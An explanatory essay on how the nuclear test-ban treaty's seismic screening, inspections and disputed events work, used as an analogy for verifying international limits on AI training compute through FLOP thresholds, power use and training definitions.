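A large earthquake produces clear surface waves at many stations, so the program can reliably compare Ms with mb. Near magnitude 4, surface waves often disappear in the background noise. The IDC listed no Ms for North Korea's first test, which had an mb of 4.1. This also explains why the SSEB contains a smaller share of the bulletin's events, only 60 to 65 per cent, in years with an extraordinary earthquake.

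The cut-off at 3.5 matters because the treaty bans explosions of any size. Murphy and colleagues use a relation between magnitude and yield based on the former Soviet test site at Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan:

mb = 4.45 + 0.75 × log₁₀ W

Here W is the yield in kilotons of TNT. An mb of 3.5 corresponds to about 0.05 kilotons, or 50 tons. This is only a rough estimate, because the relation was derived mostly from much larger explosions. For the 2009 North Korean test, the researchers' preferred yield, 4.6 kilotons, was about twice what the relation gives. Softer rock or a large underground cavity would also weaken the waves, so a much bigger explosion could stay below 3.5. It would remain in the screened bulletin if the stations detected it and it met the REB's criteria, but it would be among thousands of small earthquakes that nobody has tested.

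From 2018 to 2024, the screened bulletins listed more than 170,000 events, and no state announced a nuclear test. Governments must therefore use something other than the automatic screen to choose the few events that deserve a closer look.

### The 2009 test and the old line

North Korea's second test, on 25 May 2009, nearly failed to make it into the screened bulletin. At the time, the IDC separated earthquakes from possible explosions with this line:

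Ms = 1.25 × mb − 2.2

The program screened out an event if its Ms was above the line by more than the margin of error. The REB gave the North Korean test an mb of 4.5 and an Ms of 3.6. At mb 4.5, the line is at

1.25 × 4.5 − 2.2 = 3.425,

so the test was 0.175 units above it, on the earthquake side. It stayed in the bulletin only because the margin of error reached back across the line. Murphy and colleagues put the 2006 test just below the line, using an Ms that they had measured themselves.

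Karl Koch of Germany's Federal Institute for Geosciences and Natural Resources re-examined the recordings to check whether the Ms was wrong. His paper, *Re-examination of Surface Wave Magnitude Estimates for the North Korean Event*, reports that the Ms was an average from 15 stations. Six gave values well above the average, and all six lay to the west and north-west of the test site. Seven gave values well below it, and one of these was not measuring a real signal from the test. Koch then found usable surface waves at seven more stations in the treaty's network, mostly in the direction where the values were high. The average rose to 3.74, which is 0.315 above the old line.

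According to Koch (2010), in *Analysis of Reviewed Event Bulletin reported surface wave magnitudes*, the program would most likely have screened out the test if it had used these additional data. This result is uncomfortable for the screen's designers, because more and better measurements would have made it remove a nuclear explosion that North Korea had already announced.

### The new line

The two tests prompted a review of the IDC's screening. In 2012, Neil Selby, Peter Marshall and David Bowers, British specialists in telling explosions from earthquakes, recommended changing the slope of the line from 1.25 to 1. The old screen was most likely to misclassify small explosions, because the line was closer to the average explosion at low magnitudes. Anderson and Selby give −1.4 as the average Ms − mb for explosions. On the old line, Ms − mb was −0.7 at mb 6, a gap of 0.7 from that average,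 but −1.2 at mb 4, a gap of only 0.2. With a slope of 1, the gap is the same at every magnitude.

The other change concerns the margin of error. If each station's measurement is off by a random amount, averaging over many stations makes the error small. But if the rock around the explosion makes the surface waves unusually strong, they will be too strong at all the stations, and averaging doesn't help. Anderson and Selby therefore separate the two kinds of error. Their test calculates

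Z = (Ms − mb + 1.4) ÷ √(0.15 + 0.1/n)

where n is the number of stations that measured Ms. The 0.1 stands for the stations' random errors and shrinks as n grows. The 0.15 stands for errors that all the stations share, and it does not shrink. Z is then the distance between the event and the average explosion, in units of the expected error.

For the 2009 test they used measurements collected by the International Seismological Centre, with an mb of 4.62 and an Ms of 3.687 from 27 stations:

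Z = (3.687 − 4.62 + 1.4) ÷ √(0.15 + 0.1/27) = 0.467 ÷ 0.392 = 1.19

About 12 per cent of explosions would look at least this much like an earthquake, which is far too many to rule out an explosion. Leaving out the 0.15 means dividing the same 0.467 by 0.061, which gives a Z of 7.7. The program would then classify the event as almost certainly an earthquake, even with the better slope. Handling the shared error correctly was therefore at least as important as the new slope.

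If the screen is allowed to wrongly remove one explosion in 40, and many stations have measured Ms, these figures put the limit at −1.4 + 1.96 × √0.15, or −0.64, which is easy to compare with the old limit.

| | Old line | New line |
|---|---|---|
| Formula | Ms = 1.25 mb − 2.2 | Ms = mb − 0.64 |
| Ms on the line at mb 4.5 | 3.425 | 3.86 |
| 2009 test, IDC's Ms of 3.6 | 0.175 above | 0.26 below |
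| 2009 test, Koch's Ms of 3.74 | 0.315 above | 0.12 below |

With the new line, the test stays in the bulletin even with Koch's higher value and no further margin of error.

More caution also leaves more earthquakes in the bulletin. The yearly figures in Villagrán and colleagues fit this. The share of reviewed events classed as "not screened out" rose from 3.9 per cent in 2009 to 10 per cent in 2010 and 14 per cent in 2012. Of the events it tested, the program removed 90 per cent in 2009 and 71 per cent in 2012. The researchers do not connect this change with the revision, and part of it may have come from the growing network, since the share of events with insufficient data fell over the same years. But the timing suggests that the revision accounts for a large part of it.

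### The danger of calibrating on a few test sites

The old screening line had done well on known explosions. Fisk, Bottone and colleagues (2000), in *Event Characterization Development and Analysis at the Prototype IDC*, checked the original screening tests against 45 explosions in Nevada and 48 at Semipalatinsk. They also ran them on more than 30,000 events from the 1996 and 1997 bulletins, but only two of these were nuclear tests, both at China's Lop Nor site. So almost all the evidence of how explosions behave came from Nevada and Semipalatinsk.

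Murphy and colleagues explain why these places may have been misleading. Many of the Nevada tests took place in softer rock than North Korea's. At Semipalatinsk, the rock was under strong horizontal pressure. The explosions released some of this stored strain, and the rock's movement partly cancelled the surface waves, which lowered Ms and made the explosions unusually easy to recognise. In North Korea, the released strain slightly increased the surface waves instead.

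That does not solve the puzzle, because the researchers calculated that the strain added only 0.06 to the Ms of the 2009 test. The explosion's yield was estimated at 32 kilotons from its surface waves alone, but at 2.2 kilotons from its mb. Murphy and colleagues called this a "troubling unexplained anomaly". After North Korea's third test, Selby wrote that the physical basis of the comparison was still not fully understood. In *Effects of Secondary Sources of Underground Nuclear Explosions*, Xu, Ni and colleagues later examined whether other rock movements set off by the explosions could explain the anomaly.

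The new line therefore allows for unusual explosions without explaining them, but it is based on a wider range of sites. *Electronic Supplement to mb:Ms Event Screening Revisited*, by Selby, Marshall and Bowers, lists sources for explosions in the South Pacific, Algeria, India, Pakistan and the Russian Arctic, and at the older sites. A test in another kind of rock could still fall outside that range.

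An AI monitoring system could easily repeat this mistake. Suppose researchers develop a test that recognises AI training from a data centre's power use, and calibrate it on a few centres with one make of chip. It might work almost perfectly there and still fail at a site with different chips or cooling. As far as anyone knows, North Korea did nothing to make its explosions look like earthquakes, but a developer who wanted to hide a training run could choose the hardware, building and software to evade the test.

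The quality of the measurements is a further weakness. Analysts review the events in the REB, but a program decides which surface waves belong to which event (Condon, Keeble and Selby, 2022, *Towards Assessing the Quality of Surface Waves in the Reviewed Event Bulletin*). The program sometimes assigns waves from a very distant event to a nearer one. If it assigned the strong surface waves of a distant earthquake to a small explosion, they would raise the explosion's Ms and could cause it to be screened out as an earthquake.

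Seismologists are also looking for methods that use more of the recorded wave. In *Calculating Full Moment Tensor Solutions using Earthquake and Announced Nuclear Test Datasets*, Ogden, Selby and colleagues (2025) tried to reconstruct how the ground moved at the source, including whether it expanded, collapsed or slipped sideways. They used the six North Korean tests, a collapse at the test site and five earthquakes from the wider region. The three kinds of event formed separate groups, which is promising. But when they analysed the collapse in a different frequency band, it looked like an explosion. The method also needs a good model of the local rock, and this trial covered only one test site.

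### Who receives the screened bulletin

Users can subscribe to the bulletins by email. The REB has 117 subscriptions. The SEB, which lists the same events with their scores and categories, has 31, and the screened bulletin has 15. These figures count some national data centres as one user and also include individual users.

Villagrán and colleagues think the low numbers may reflect less interest in the screened products. But subscriptions are only a rough measure of use, and there are practical reasons to prefer the other two bulletins. Anyone who receives the SEB can quickly remove the screened-out events, and still has them if the screen turns out to be wrong. A government that relies on its own seismologists may want to apply its own tests to the full REB. Lack of familiarity with screening may also contribute. Villagrán and colleagues consider screening very important for verifying the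 treaty, but point out that the IDC's training courses for national data centres include no lectures or exercises on it.

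## Who decides whether an event was a nuclear test

The states parties, the countries that have joined the treaty, decide whether an event was a nuclear test. The treaty's protocol, in the CTBTO (2023) edition, leaves them "final judgements with regard to the nature of any event". Staff at the International Data Centre (IDC) report when and where the event happened, how large it was and how it scored on the screening tests, but they do not announce that it was a nuclear test.

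The protocol also entitles governments to free help with those judgements. A government can ask the IDC to apply that government's own screening criteria to the bulletins, or to install software that calculates measurements the IDC doesn't normally use. It can also send other data and ask the IDC's experts to help identify the source of an event. The result counts as the work of the government that asked, although every other member may see it. CTBTO staff therefore never have to accuse a member state. The drawback is that two governments can draw opposite conclusions from the same recordings, and nobody at the CTBTO has the authority to decide between them.

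### Asking for an explanation

A government that suspects a violation should normally begin by questioning the suspected state. Under the *1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (Centre for International Law, 1996), it can ask directly, and the suspected state must answer within 48 hours. It can also ask through the Executive Council, a body of 51 member states that oversees compliance. The Council passes the question on within 24 hours, the suspected state again has 48 hours to answer, and the Council forwards the reply within another 24. If the answer is unsatisfactory, the government can ask for more information and then call a Council meeting.

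These steps are optional. A government that thinks the evidence will disappear can request an inspection at once.

### On-site inspection

Any state party may request an inspection on another's territory, but the CTBTO's staff may not request one. The request must be based on IMS data, technical information the state has lawfully collected with its own satellites or instruments, or both. The CTBTO then handles the request quickly.

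| Deadline | Step |
|---|---|
| 6 hours after the request | The Director-General, who heads the CTBTO's staff, informs the accused state |
| 24 hours after the request | All other states parties receive the request |
| 72 hours after the Director-General asks for an explanation | The accused state must reply |
| 96 hours after the request | The Executive Council votes |
| 6 days after the request | Inspectors arrive in the country |

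Approving an inspection takes at least 30 of the Council's 51 votes, so an abstention has the same effect as a vote against. Once the inspection begins, the inspectors send a progress report within 25 days, and their work continues unless a majority of the whole Council votes to stop it. They have 60 days, and the Council can give them up to 70 more. Drilling for samples needs a separate majority vote.

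The accused state cannot refuse an inspection that the Council has approved, though it may protect secrets unrelated to the inspection. Except during drilling, the team may have no more than 40 members in the country. The *Protocol to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* bars citizens of both the accusing and the accused state from joining the team. The accusing state may propose an observer, and the accused state can refuse the observer, but the refusal is recorded in the inspection report.

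The inspection timetable is short partly because the radioactive evidence decays. Neutrons from an underground explosion turn some of the calcium in the surrounding rock into argon-37, a radioactive gas that can seep to the surface. Argon-37 has a half-life of 35 days, and xenon-133, a fission product, has a half-life of about five. According to Coyne and colleagues, the inspection timetable influenced how fast the IDC has to deliver its data and bulletins. With the planned two-day deadline for the REB, a government that requested an inspection on the day of publication could have inspectors in the country about eight days after the event.

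The inspectors would still have to look in the right place. The inspection area can cover at most 1,000 square kilometres and extend no more than 50 kilometres in any direction. A circle of that area has a radius of about 18 kilometres, while the analysts' average location error was 21 kilometres for the 292 well-located events of 2013. Most of those events were small, and seismologists can locate a larger test much more accurately, particularly near the sites of earlier tests. But for a weak event in a new place, the inspectors might search the wrong area.

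After an inspection, the inspectors report their factual findings, including how much access they had, and may attach differing observations. The Executive Council then considers whether the state broke the treaty. No special voting rule covers this step, so it presumably requires the usual majority for matters of substance, two-thirds of all members, or 34 votes. Establishing a violation would therefore take more votes than sending inspectors. The Conference of all states parties can suspend a violator's rights or recommend joint action under international law. In urgent cases, the Council can take the matter directly to the United Nations.

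The Council also considers whether the accuser abused its right to an inspection. If the Council finds a request frivolous or abusive, it can charge the accuser for the preparations and suspend its right to make further requests.

### Why nobody can order an inspection today

All these powers begin only when the treaty enters into force. Giovannini notes in *The CTBT at 25 and Beyond* (2021) that this applies to formal consultation and clarification as well as inspections, and that states currently send their station data voluntarily. Governments can still question each other through ordinary diplomacy, but the government being questioned has no duty to answer and no deadline.

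The part of the system that could resolve a doubtful case therefore exists only on paper and in exercises.

### The six North Korean tests

All six nuclear tests that governments have announced this century took place at Punggye-ri, in north-eastern North Korea. The IMS detected every one, as CTBTO Executive Secretary Robert Floyd noted in a statement on 6 February (CTBTO, 2026).

| Date | IDC magnitude (mb) |
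|---|---|
| 9 October 2006 | 4.1 |
| 25 May 2009 | 4.5 |
| 12 February 2013 | 4.9 |
| 6 January 2016 | 4.8 |
| 9 September 2016 | 5.1 |
| 3 September 2017 | 6.1 |

Twenty-two of the network's seismic stations recorded the first test, 61 the second and 94 the third. The tests were getting larger, but the network was growing too. By 2017 the waves were about 100 times as large as in 2006.

Only radioactive debris could prove that the explosions were nuclear. Specialists can distinguish an explosion's fission products from the releases of power stations and reprocessing plants, according to Coyne and colleagues, but North Korea's tests show that this evidence can arrive late or not at all. In 2006, xenon-133 reached a station at Yellowknife in northern Canada about two weeks after the explosion. The network found no radioactive traces of the 2009 test, even though that explosion was larger.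 It detected nothing from the 2013 test until 55 days afterward, when a station at Takasaki in Japan recorded two forms of xenon in proportions that fitted fission on about the date of the test.

The UN Security Council imposed sanctions on North Korea without such proof on 14 October 2006, five days after the country's first test and before the xenon had reached Yellowknife. North Korea had announced the test, so the Council had little need for laboratory evidence.

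Seismic monitoring detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests, including one of well under a kiloton. But North Korea wanted the world to know about its tests and made no serious attempt to hide them, which limits what this record can prove. A state that kept its test small, muffled the explosion and denied everything would be a much harder case.

### The Kara Sea, August 1997

On 16 August 1997, less than a year after the treaty opened for signature, seismic stations recorded an event of about magnitude 3.5 near Novaya Zemlya, the Arctic archipelago where Russia has its test site. American intelligence had noticed activity at the site around the same time. American officials suspected a nuclear test and asked Russia for an explanation, and newspapers reported the suspicion within two weeks. Russia replied that the event was an earthquake.

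The location was the strongest evidence in Russia's favour. Seismologists placed the event under the Kara Sea, roughly 130 kilometres from the test site. A second, much smaller event followed in the same area about four hours later, as one would expect of an aftershock. In November the CIA announced that a panel of outside experts had found that the event was not nuclear and was unrelated to the activity at the test site. The panel could not tell for certain from the seismic data whether it was an earthquake or a non-nuclear explosion.

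So the accusation failed even though the event's exact nature remained uncertain. Officials had linked activity at the test site to a tremor that merely happened at about the same time. An accurate location for the tremor was enough to show that the two were unrelated, though it would have helped less if the tremor had occurred directly under the test site.

### North Korea, May 2010

The second dispute began in mid-May 2010, when stations in South Korea, Japan and Russia detected radioactive xenon and other fission products. In 2012 Lars-Erik De Geer, a Swedish specialist in radioactive debris, argued that the mixture pointed to a very small North Korean nuclear test. Critics thought a reactor could have released it. No known seismic event matched the suspected explosion.

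Two seismologists in China, Miao Zhang and Lianxing Wen, then searched the recordings of stations near the North Korean border and found a small seismic event. They dated it to 12 May 2010, placed it at the test site and estimated its magnitude at only 1.4, which would mean a yield of about three tons if it was an explosion. The Reviewed Event Bulletin is complete down to magnitude 3.9, and an event of that size produces waves about 300 times larger.

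This looked like strong confirmation, because two independent kinds of evidence now pointed to the same place and roughly the same date. But in 2017 a group led by Won-Young Kim of Columbia University compared the event's P and S waves with those of known explosions and earthquakes in the region, and concluded that it looked more like an earthquake. If so, it doesn't explain the radioactive traces, which may have come from a reactor or from an explosion too small or too well muffled for anyone to have found. North Korea never announced a test, and no inspector has looked for one.

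Some experts find even this untidy result reassuring. In The Christian Science Monitor's *Nukes or quakes?*, seismologist Keith Koper says a country could not get away with cheating on the ban, because any real test would be much larger than this event. That is plausible for a conventional test in North Korea, which has sensitive stations close to its borders. It is less convincing for a test deep inside a large country or in a cavity. Even a nuclear explosion of a few tons would also violate the treaty.

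### Lop Nor, June 2020

The most recent dispute is also the most serious, because one nuclear power has accused another. On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, a US under secretary of state, said that China had secretly carried out a nuclear test at Lop Nor, its test site in the western desert, on 22 June 2020. Floyd responded the same day that the IMS had detected no event "consistent with the characteristics of a nuclear weapon test explosion" at the time of the alleged test, and that later, more detailed analyses had not changed that finding.

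In an interview on 11 February, China's ambassador in Vienna, Li Song, rejected the accusation and cited Floyd's statement, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026).

Six days later Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, said a station in Kazakhstan had recorded a magnitude 2.75 event about 720 kilometres away, at Lop Nor. He saw "very little possibility that it is anything other than an explosion" (OPB, *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test*, 2026). The station, PS23, belongs to the IMS (ThePrint), so all the treaty's members could examine the data the United States was relying on.

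In a second statement, dated 17 February, Floyd said the network had detected two very small seismic events, 12 seconds apart, at 09:18 UTC (CTBTO, 2026). They were far below about 500 tonnes of TNT, the level at which the network can identify events consistent with a nuclear test, so nobody could confidently determine their cause "with this data alone".

The two statements are compatible, though they understandably caused confusion. A signal at one station is normally not enough for an event to be included in the IDC's bulletins, and this event was in any case below the screening program's cut-off. The first statement therefore meant only that the network had not identified a nuclear test, but Li treated it as evidence that no test had taken place.

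Independent specialists have analyzed the data further. Ben Dando, head of seismology and verification at NORSAR, found that the ratios of different waves were consistent with an explosion. But the signal was weak and came from a single station, and he told NPR that a natural event was still possible (Connecticut Public (2026)). The 12-second interval is also inconclusive, because two closely spaced jolts can come from an explosion and the collapse of the cavity it leaves, or from earthquakes (Science, *Allegations of a Chinese nuclear blast may reignite weapons testing* (2026)).

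The coordinates in the CTBTO's second statement put the two events about 59 kilometres apart. An explosion and the collapse it caused would have to be in the same place. But with so little data, the locations may be wrong by more than that distance, so the separation is weak evidence against an explosion.

Ivan Kitov, a seismologist who has worked at the IDC, used a more sensitive method in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020* (2026). He took recordings of 76 earlier events in the region as templates and searched three days of IMS data for waves with a similar shape. Template matching can find a familiar pattern in noise where the IDC's normal program would detect nothing. Kitov estimates that it improves the detection threshold by a factor of ten.

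The search found 30 candidate events, 12 of them on 22 June. Most were in areas with known earthquakes or industry, and 20 of the 30 occurred between 6 a.m. and 3 p.m., which suggested mining. No analyst had checked them. The REB listed only one event in the area during those days, with an mb of 3.87. CSIS's *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur* lists what is evidently the same event at magnitude 4.1 and about 200 kilometres from the test site, too far away to be related. Kitov reports no sign of a test, but the method works best for events close to one of the templates. The templates came from bulletins since 2003, and China's last announced test was in 1996, so an explosion at the test site might well have matched none of them.

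The event's small size doesn't refute the American claim. By the Semipalatinsk relation used for the screening cut-off, a magnitude of 2.75 corresponds to about five tons of TNT. But a state can weaken the waves by setting off the explosion in a large underground cavity, a technique called decoupling. Kitov gives a factor of five to ten for a long, tunnel-like cavity and more for a spherical one. If the waves were ten times weaker than normal, the magnitude would be one unit too low, and the same calculation gives

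log₁₀ W = (3.75 − 4.45) ÷ 0.75 = −0.93, so W ≈ 0.12 kilotons,

or about 120 tons. The relation is shaky for such small explosions. Even so, the same recording could fit an explosion of five tons, one of more than a hundred, or a minor earthquake.

Evidence from outside seismology has not helped much. CSIS, a Washington research institute, examined satellite images of the site and found nothing that clearly supported or disproved the accusation. PISM (2026), a Polish institute, points out that the US government may have other, unreleased intelligence, but could also have mistaken a large conventional explosion or a permitted subcritical experiment for a nuclear test.

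An inspection in the summer of 2020 might have settled whether the event was a nuclear test, but 30 governments would have had to vote for one based on a signal from a single station. The inspection area could not have included both of the CTBTO's locations, because they are more than 50 kilometres apart. By the time the accusation became public, nearly 60 half-lives had passed for any argon-37, so effectively none was left. Drilling might still find longer-lived debris, but someone would first have to know where to drill.

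### Disputes near the detection limit

The three disputed events had magnitudes of about 3.5, 1.4 and 2.75, while all six announced North Korean tests were above 3.9. Larger events near test sites are much easier to identify. *The 27 February 2022 Lop Nor Earthquake* (Gibbons, Chaves and Fisk, 2022) could compare the waves from an mb 4.8 event close to Lop Nor with those of past earthquakes and nuclear tests, and found that the event resembled the earthquakes.

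Better sensors would allow the same comparison for smaller events, but they would also detect many more of them. *North Korea Stopped Nuclear Testing in 2017* (Starr, 2026) reports that the North Korean tests have triggered nearly 1,400 earthquakes since the last explosion. Any earthquake that an instrument can barely detect could lead to a dispute.

On 30 September 2026 the US National Nuclear Security Administration set off chemical explosives underground to improve its detection of low-yield nuclear tests, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear* (2026). Such experiments can make the comparison of wave types more reliable, but determining whether a small explosion was nuclear or chemical still requires radioactive evidence or a visit to the site. Inspectors may likewise need to visit a suspicious data centre.

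## Choosing which training runs the system must catch

The disputed events in the Kara Sea, North Korea and Lop Nor all made much weaker waves than the explosion experts designed the network to detect. The treaty bans every nuclear explosion, but no network can detect every one, so the planners of the IMS in the 1990s chose a reference case. It was an explosion of one kiloton, about a fifteenth of the Hiroshima bomb, set off without any attempt to muffle it. A monitoring system for AI would need a similar reference case, but choosing one is harder because the size of a training run can be measured in several ways and developers need less computation every year to get the same result.

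### The one-kiloton explosion

The Semipalatinsk relation gives a one-kiloton explosion a body-wave magnitude of 4.45. The magnitude is closer to 4 where the rock absorbs more of the wave. From the magnitude, planners can calculate how far away a typical station can detect the waves above its background noise, and then how many stations are needed for at least three to detect an explosion anywhere on Earth. The network of 50 primary seismic stations is based on such calculations.

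The network can now detect smaller explosions than its planners required. Its bulletin's limit of about magnitude 3.9 would correspond to a little under 0.2 kilotons at Semipalatinsk, and the half-kiloton level that the CTBTO gave in the Lop Nor dispute is also below the yield the network was designed to detect.

Governments banned nuclear explosions below a kiloton as well as above it, but they built the monitoring network for the larger ones and relied on inspections and their own intelligence services for the rest. An AI agreement could also prohibit training runs that outside sensors would probably miss, if governments knew which runs those were and had another way to check for them.

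A one-kiloton explosion shakes the ground as much today as it did in 1996, so nobody has had to revise the reference case for test-ban monitoring. But a training run of 10^26 FLOP produces a far better model today than it did three years ago.

### Total, rate, facility size and time

Two formulas connect the quantities that an agreement could limit:

total FLOP = chips × useful FLOP per second per chip × seconds

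power = chips × power per chip

The total computation used in a training run, in FLOP, is the best guide to how capable the model will be, but nobody can measure it from outside the building. The rate of computation, in FLOP per second, depends on the hardware at a site, so inspectors can check it before a run begins. Outsiders can observe a site's power and cooling. A developer could spread a run over many small sites, so a limit on single facilities needs another rule for sites that work together.

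The agreement would also have to say how quickly monitors must detect a run. Suppose it prohibits runs above 10^26 FLOP, and monitors need 60 days to notice a run, confirm their suspicion and get inspectors to the site. A developer using more than about 48,000 H100s would finish a run of that size before the inspectors arrived. To prevent this, the monitors would have to work faster, or the agreement would have to limit undeclared clusters as well as undeclared runs.

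### Thresholds in published proposals

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for AI agreements and their verification. Four set thresholds: a draft treaty from MIRI, which wants an international halt; *A Narrow Path* by Andrea Miotti and colleagues; *Keep the Future Human* by Anthony Aguirre; and a plan for a global "pause button" by Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues.

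| Proposal | Monitored or licensed above | Prohibited above | Limits on clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | 10^22 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP, or 10^23 for further training of a finished model | Monitored above 16 H100s |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | None given | 10^25 FLOP | None given |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP | Licensed above 10^17 FLOP per second, prohibited above 10^19 |
| Aguirre | 10^25 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP | Licensed above 10^18 FLOP per second, prohibited above 10^20 |

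The prohibition thresholds differ by a factor of a thousand, mostly because the proposals have different aims. MIRI wants to stop the development of more capable models, so it sets its limit well below the largest current runs. Miotti and Aguirre would allow larger runs under licence.

The limits on clusters determine how long a violation would take. If training uses 40 per cent of a cluster's rated speed, a cluster at Aguirre's upper limit would reach 10^27 FLOP in about nine and a half months. At Miotti's limit, which is ten times lower, it would take nearly eight years. With MIRI's limit of 16 H100s, a developer could reach 10^22 FLOP in 18 days on a cluster too small to be monitored, but would need about five years to reach 10^24. MIRI's prohibition therefore relies heavily on its cluster limit for enforcement.

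Existing laws use compute thresholds to decide which developers have extra duties. The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25 FLOP, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026). A 2023 US order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required reports on clusters with fast network links and a capacity of more than 10^20 operations per second, about 100,000 H100s. California's threshold for a "frontier model" is 10^26 operations. The law firm Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that this count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

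These laws rely on developers' own figures. Ansari found no jurisdiction with an independent technical way to check those figures or to confirm that a developer had disclosed every run. California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*, as published by Public.Law, requires the state's reviews of its definitions to consider whether anyone other than the developer can verify that a model is covered.

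### From FLOP to megawatts

One must convert a threshold into power to see what it means for a sensor outside the building. The table below extends the earlier example of a 10^26 FLOP run to the other thresholds. It again assumes 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP per second per H100, 1.3 kilowatts per chip, and a run of exactly 90 days.

| Total FLOP | H100s for a 90-day run | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | 3 | 4 kW |
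| 10^23 | 32 | 42 kW |
| 10^24 | 320 | 420 kW |
| 10^25 | 3,200 | 4 MW |
| 10^26 | 32,000 | 42 MW |
| 10^27 | 320,000 | 420 MW |

The published thresholds range from the electrical load of a large kitchen to the output of a medium-sized power station, which is too wide a range for any single kind of sensor to cover.

The power per chip is uncertain. Koopmanschap and Barten use 1 kilowatt, which would reduce the 42 megawatts for a 10^26 run to 32, while the earlier example's 1.4 kilowatts would raise it to 45. Newer hardware makes a bigger difference. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, reports in *Our latest work* that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPU AI chips in the third quarter of 2026, equal in capacity to 2 million H100s. Each is therefore about 2.5 times as fast as an H100. If such a chip draws 2 kilowatts with its server and cooling, which is roughly right for Nvidia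 chips of similar speed, a 90-day run of 10^26 FLOP needs about 13,000 chips and 26 megawatts. A run of 10^25 needs 1,300 chips and 2.6 megawatts.

A developer could get by with even fewer chips by using less precise numbers. Chips can typically multiply 8-bit numbers about twice as fast as 16-bit ones, so a developer who can train the model with 8-bit numbers needs about half as many chips for the same number of operations. An agreement would have to specify whether an 8-bit operation counts the same as a 16-bit one.

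The run could also take longer. Spread over a year, 10^26 FLOP needs only about 7,900 H100s and 10 megawatts. There is a practical limit to this, because a developer who starts earlier has to use older methods. If methods become three times as efficient each year, and the developer can't change them during the run, the value of a run that must end on a fixed date is proportional to

t × 3^(−t),

where t is its length in years. This is largest at t = 1 ÷ ln 3, or about 11 months. Faster progress favours even shorter runs. A developer who can adopt new methods halfway through has more reason to be patient, but a reference case that allows for runs of up to a year would cover most of the sensible choices.

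### Why a threshold ages

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines software progress as a reduction in the compute needed for a given capability. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three estimates of how fast this happens. In one, the compute required halves about every eight months, and in the other two it falls by a factor of three or four a year. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) estimated a faster rate, about sixfold a year, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*.

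If algorithmic efficiency improves threefold a year, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today will take 10^25 in about two years. On the same chips, the power needed for a 90-day run will fall from 42 megawatts to 4. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, these reductions will take 15 months. More efficient chips will bring the power down even sooner.

In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models the company released that year had used less than 10^26 FLOP. These included some of the most capable models anywhere, and outside estimates of their compute had typically been too high. Anthropic later clarified that the figure includes post-training, the further training that turns a raw model into a useful assistant, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026),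 a discussion on the forum LessWrong.

If so, a prohibition at 10^27 FLOP would have stopped none of these models, and most of them seem to fall below California's line. The consequences for outside monitoring are worse. Koopmanschap and Barten put the smallest data centre that satellites can reliably identify at about 10 megawatts. A site of that size with 5,000 current chips could perform

5,000 × 10^15 × 3.15 × 10^7 ≈ 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP

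in a year, more than most of the 2026 Claude models needed. So a developer with Anthropic's methods could probably train a model of that class in a building that satellites might miss.

Few developers have Anthropic's methods, though, so a secret project would have to invent or steal them unless they were published. The LessWrong discussion began with Plan A, a proposed slowdown in which companies would share advances in training methods. Plan A assumes that monitors could watch every cluster large enough to use those advances. One commenter concluded that secret projects would be easier than it assumes, and that a pause could not last as long. Another, Vladimir Nesov, was less alarmed. The word "most" leaves room for Anthropic's strongest models to have used more compute, and Nesov guessed 3 × 10^26 FLOP for one of them. In this view, the threshold only has to catch runs large enough to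 produce the most dangerous capabilities, which may still take more than 10^26 FLOP, but nobody outside the companies has the figures to settle this.

Small runs may also benefit less from progress than the yearly rates suggest. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many new methods help little at small scale and much more in large runs. In his invented example, one method improves efficiency 1.1-fold at 10^20 FLOP and 4-fold at 10^25 FLOP. A threshold as low as MIRI's might therefore become outdated more slowly than one at 10^26 FLOP.

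Experts disagree about whether thresholds should rise or fall. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that they must fall, because dangerous capabilities will take less and less compute. Epoch AI warns that a threshold will cover a large number of models unless regulators raise it. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts between 103 and 306 models above the EU's threshold by the end of 2028, and Ansari cites a recommendation to raise that threshold to 10^26. Regulators who want to concentrate on the few most advanced developers have good reason to raise it. But an agreement meant to keep a particular capability out of reach has to lower its threshold. The number of runs to check will then grow both because the threshold is lower and because more runs would exceed even an unchanged one.

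### Training and inference in the rule

The agreement must define training as well as set a threshold. Training used to be fairly easy to define. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* estimates that pre-training, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text, accounted for 90 to 99 per cent of training compute when legislators drafted the EU's AI Act. Developers now rely much more on other methods, which the rules often fail to count.

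Reinforcement learning is the most awkward of these. The model attempts a problem many times, a program or another model grades the attempts, and the developer adjusts the model to make the successful ones more likely. Producing the attempts is inference, the same kind of computation as answering a customer. Only the adjustment is training in the narrow sense. If the rule counts only the adjustments, a developer can do a great deal of work that improves the model without approaching the limit. If it counts all the attempts, inspectors have to find out which of a site's answers the developer later used for training.

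Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on examples produced by a larger one, raises a similar question. The agreement would have to specify whether the small model's total includes the compute used to produce the examples, or even the compute used to train the large model.

Inference can also make a finished model more capable without changing it. The UK's AI Security Institute found in *More compute, more capability* that AI agents could solve harder tasks when they were allowed more compute per task. And a company can use a great deal of inference to have models do research on their successors. A limit on the size of training runs might not restrict such self-improvement, but a proposal announced in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) would let the state cap it.

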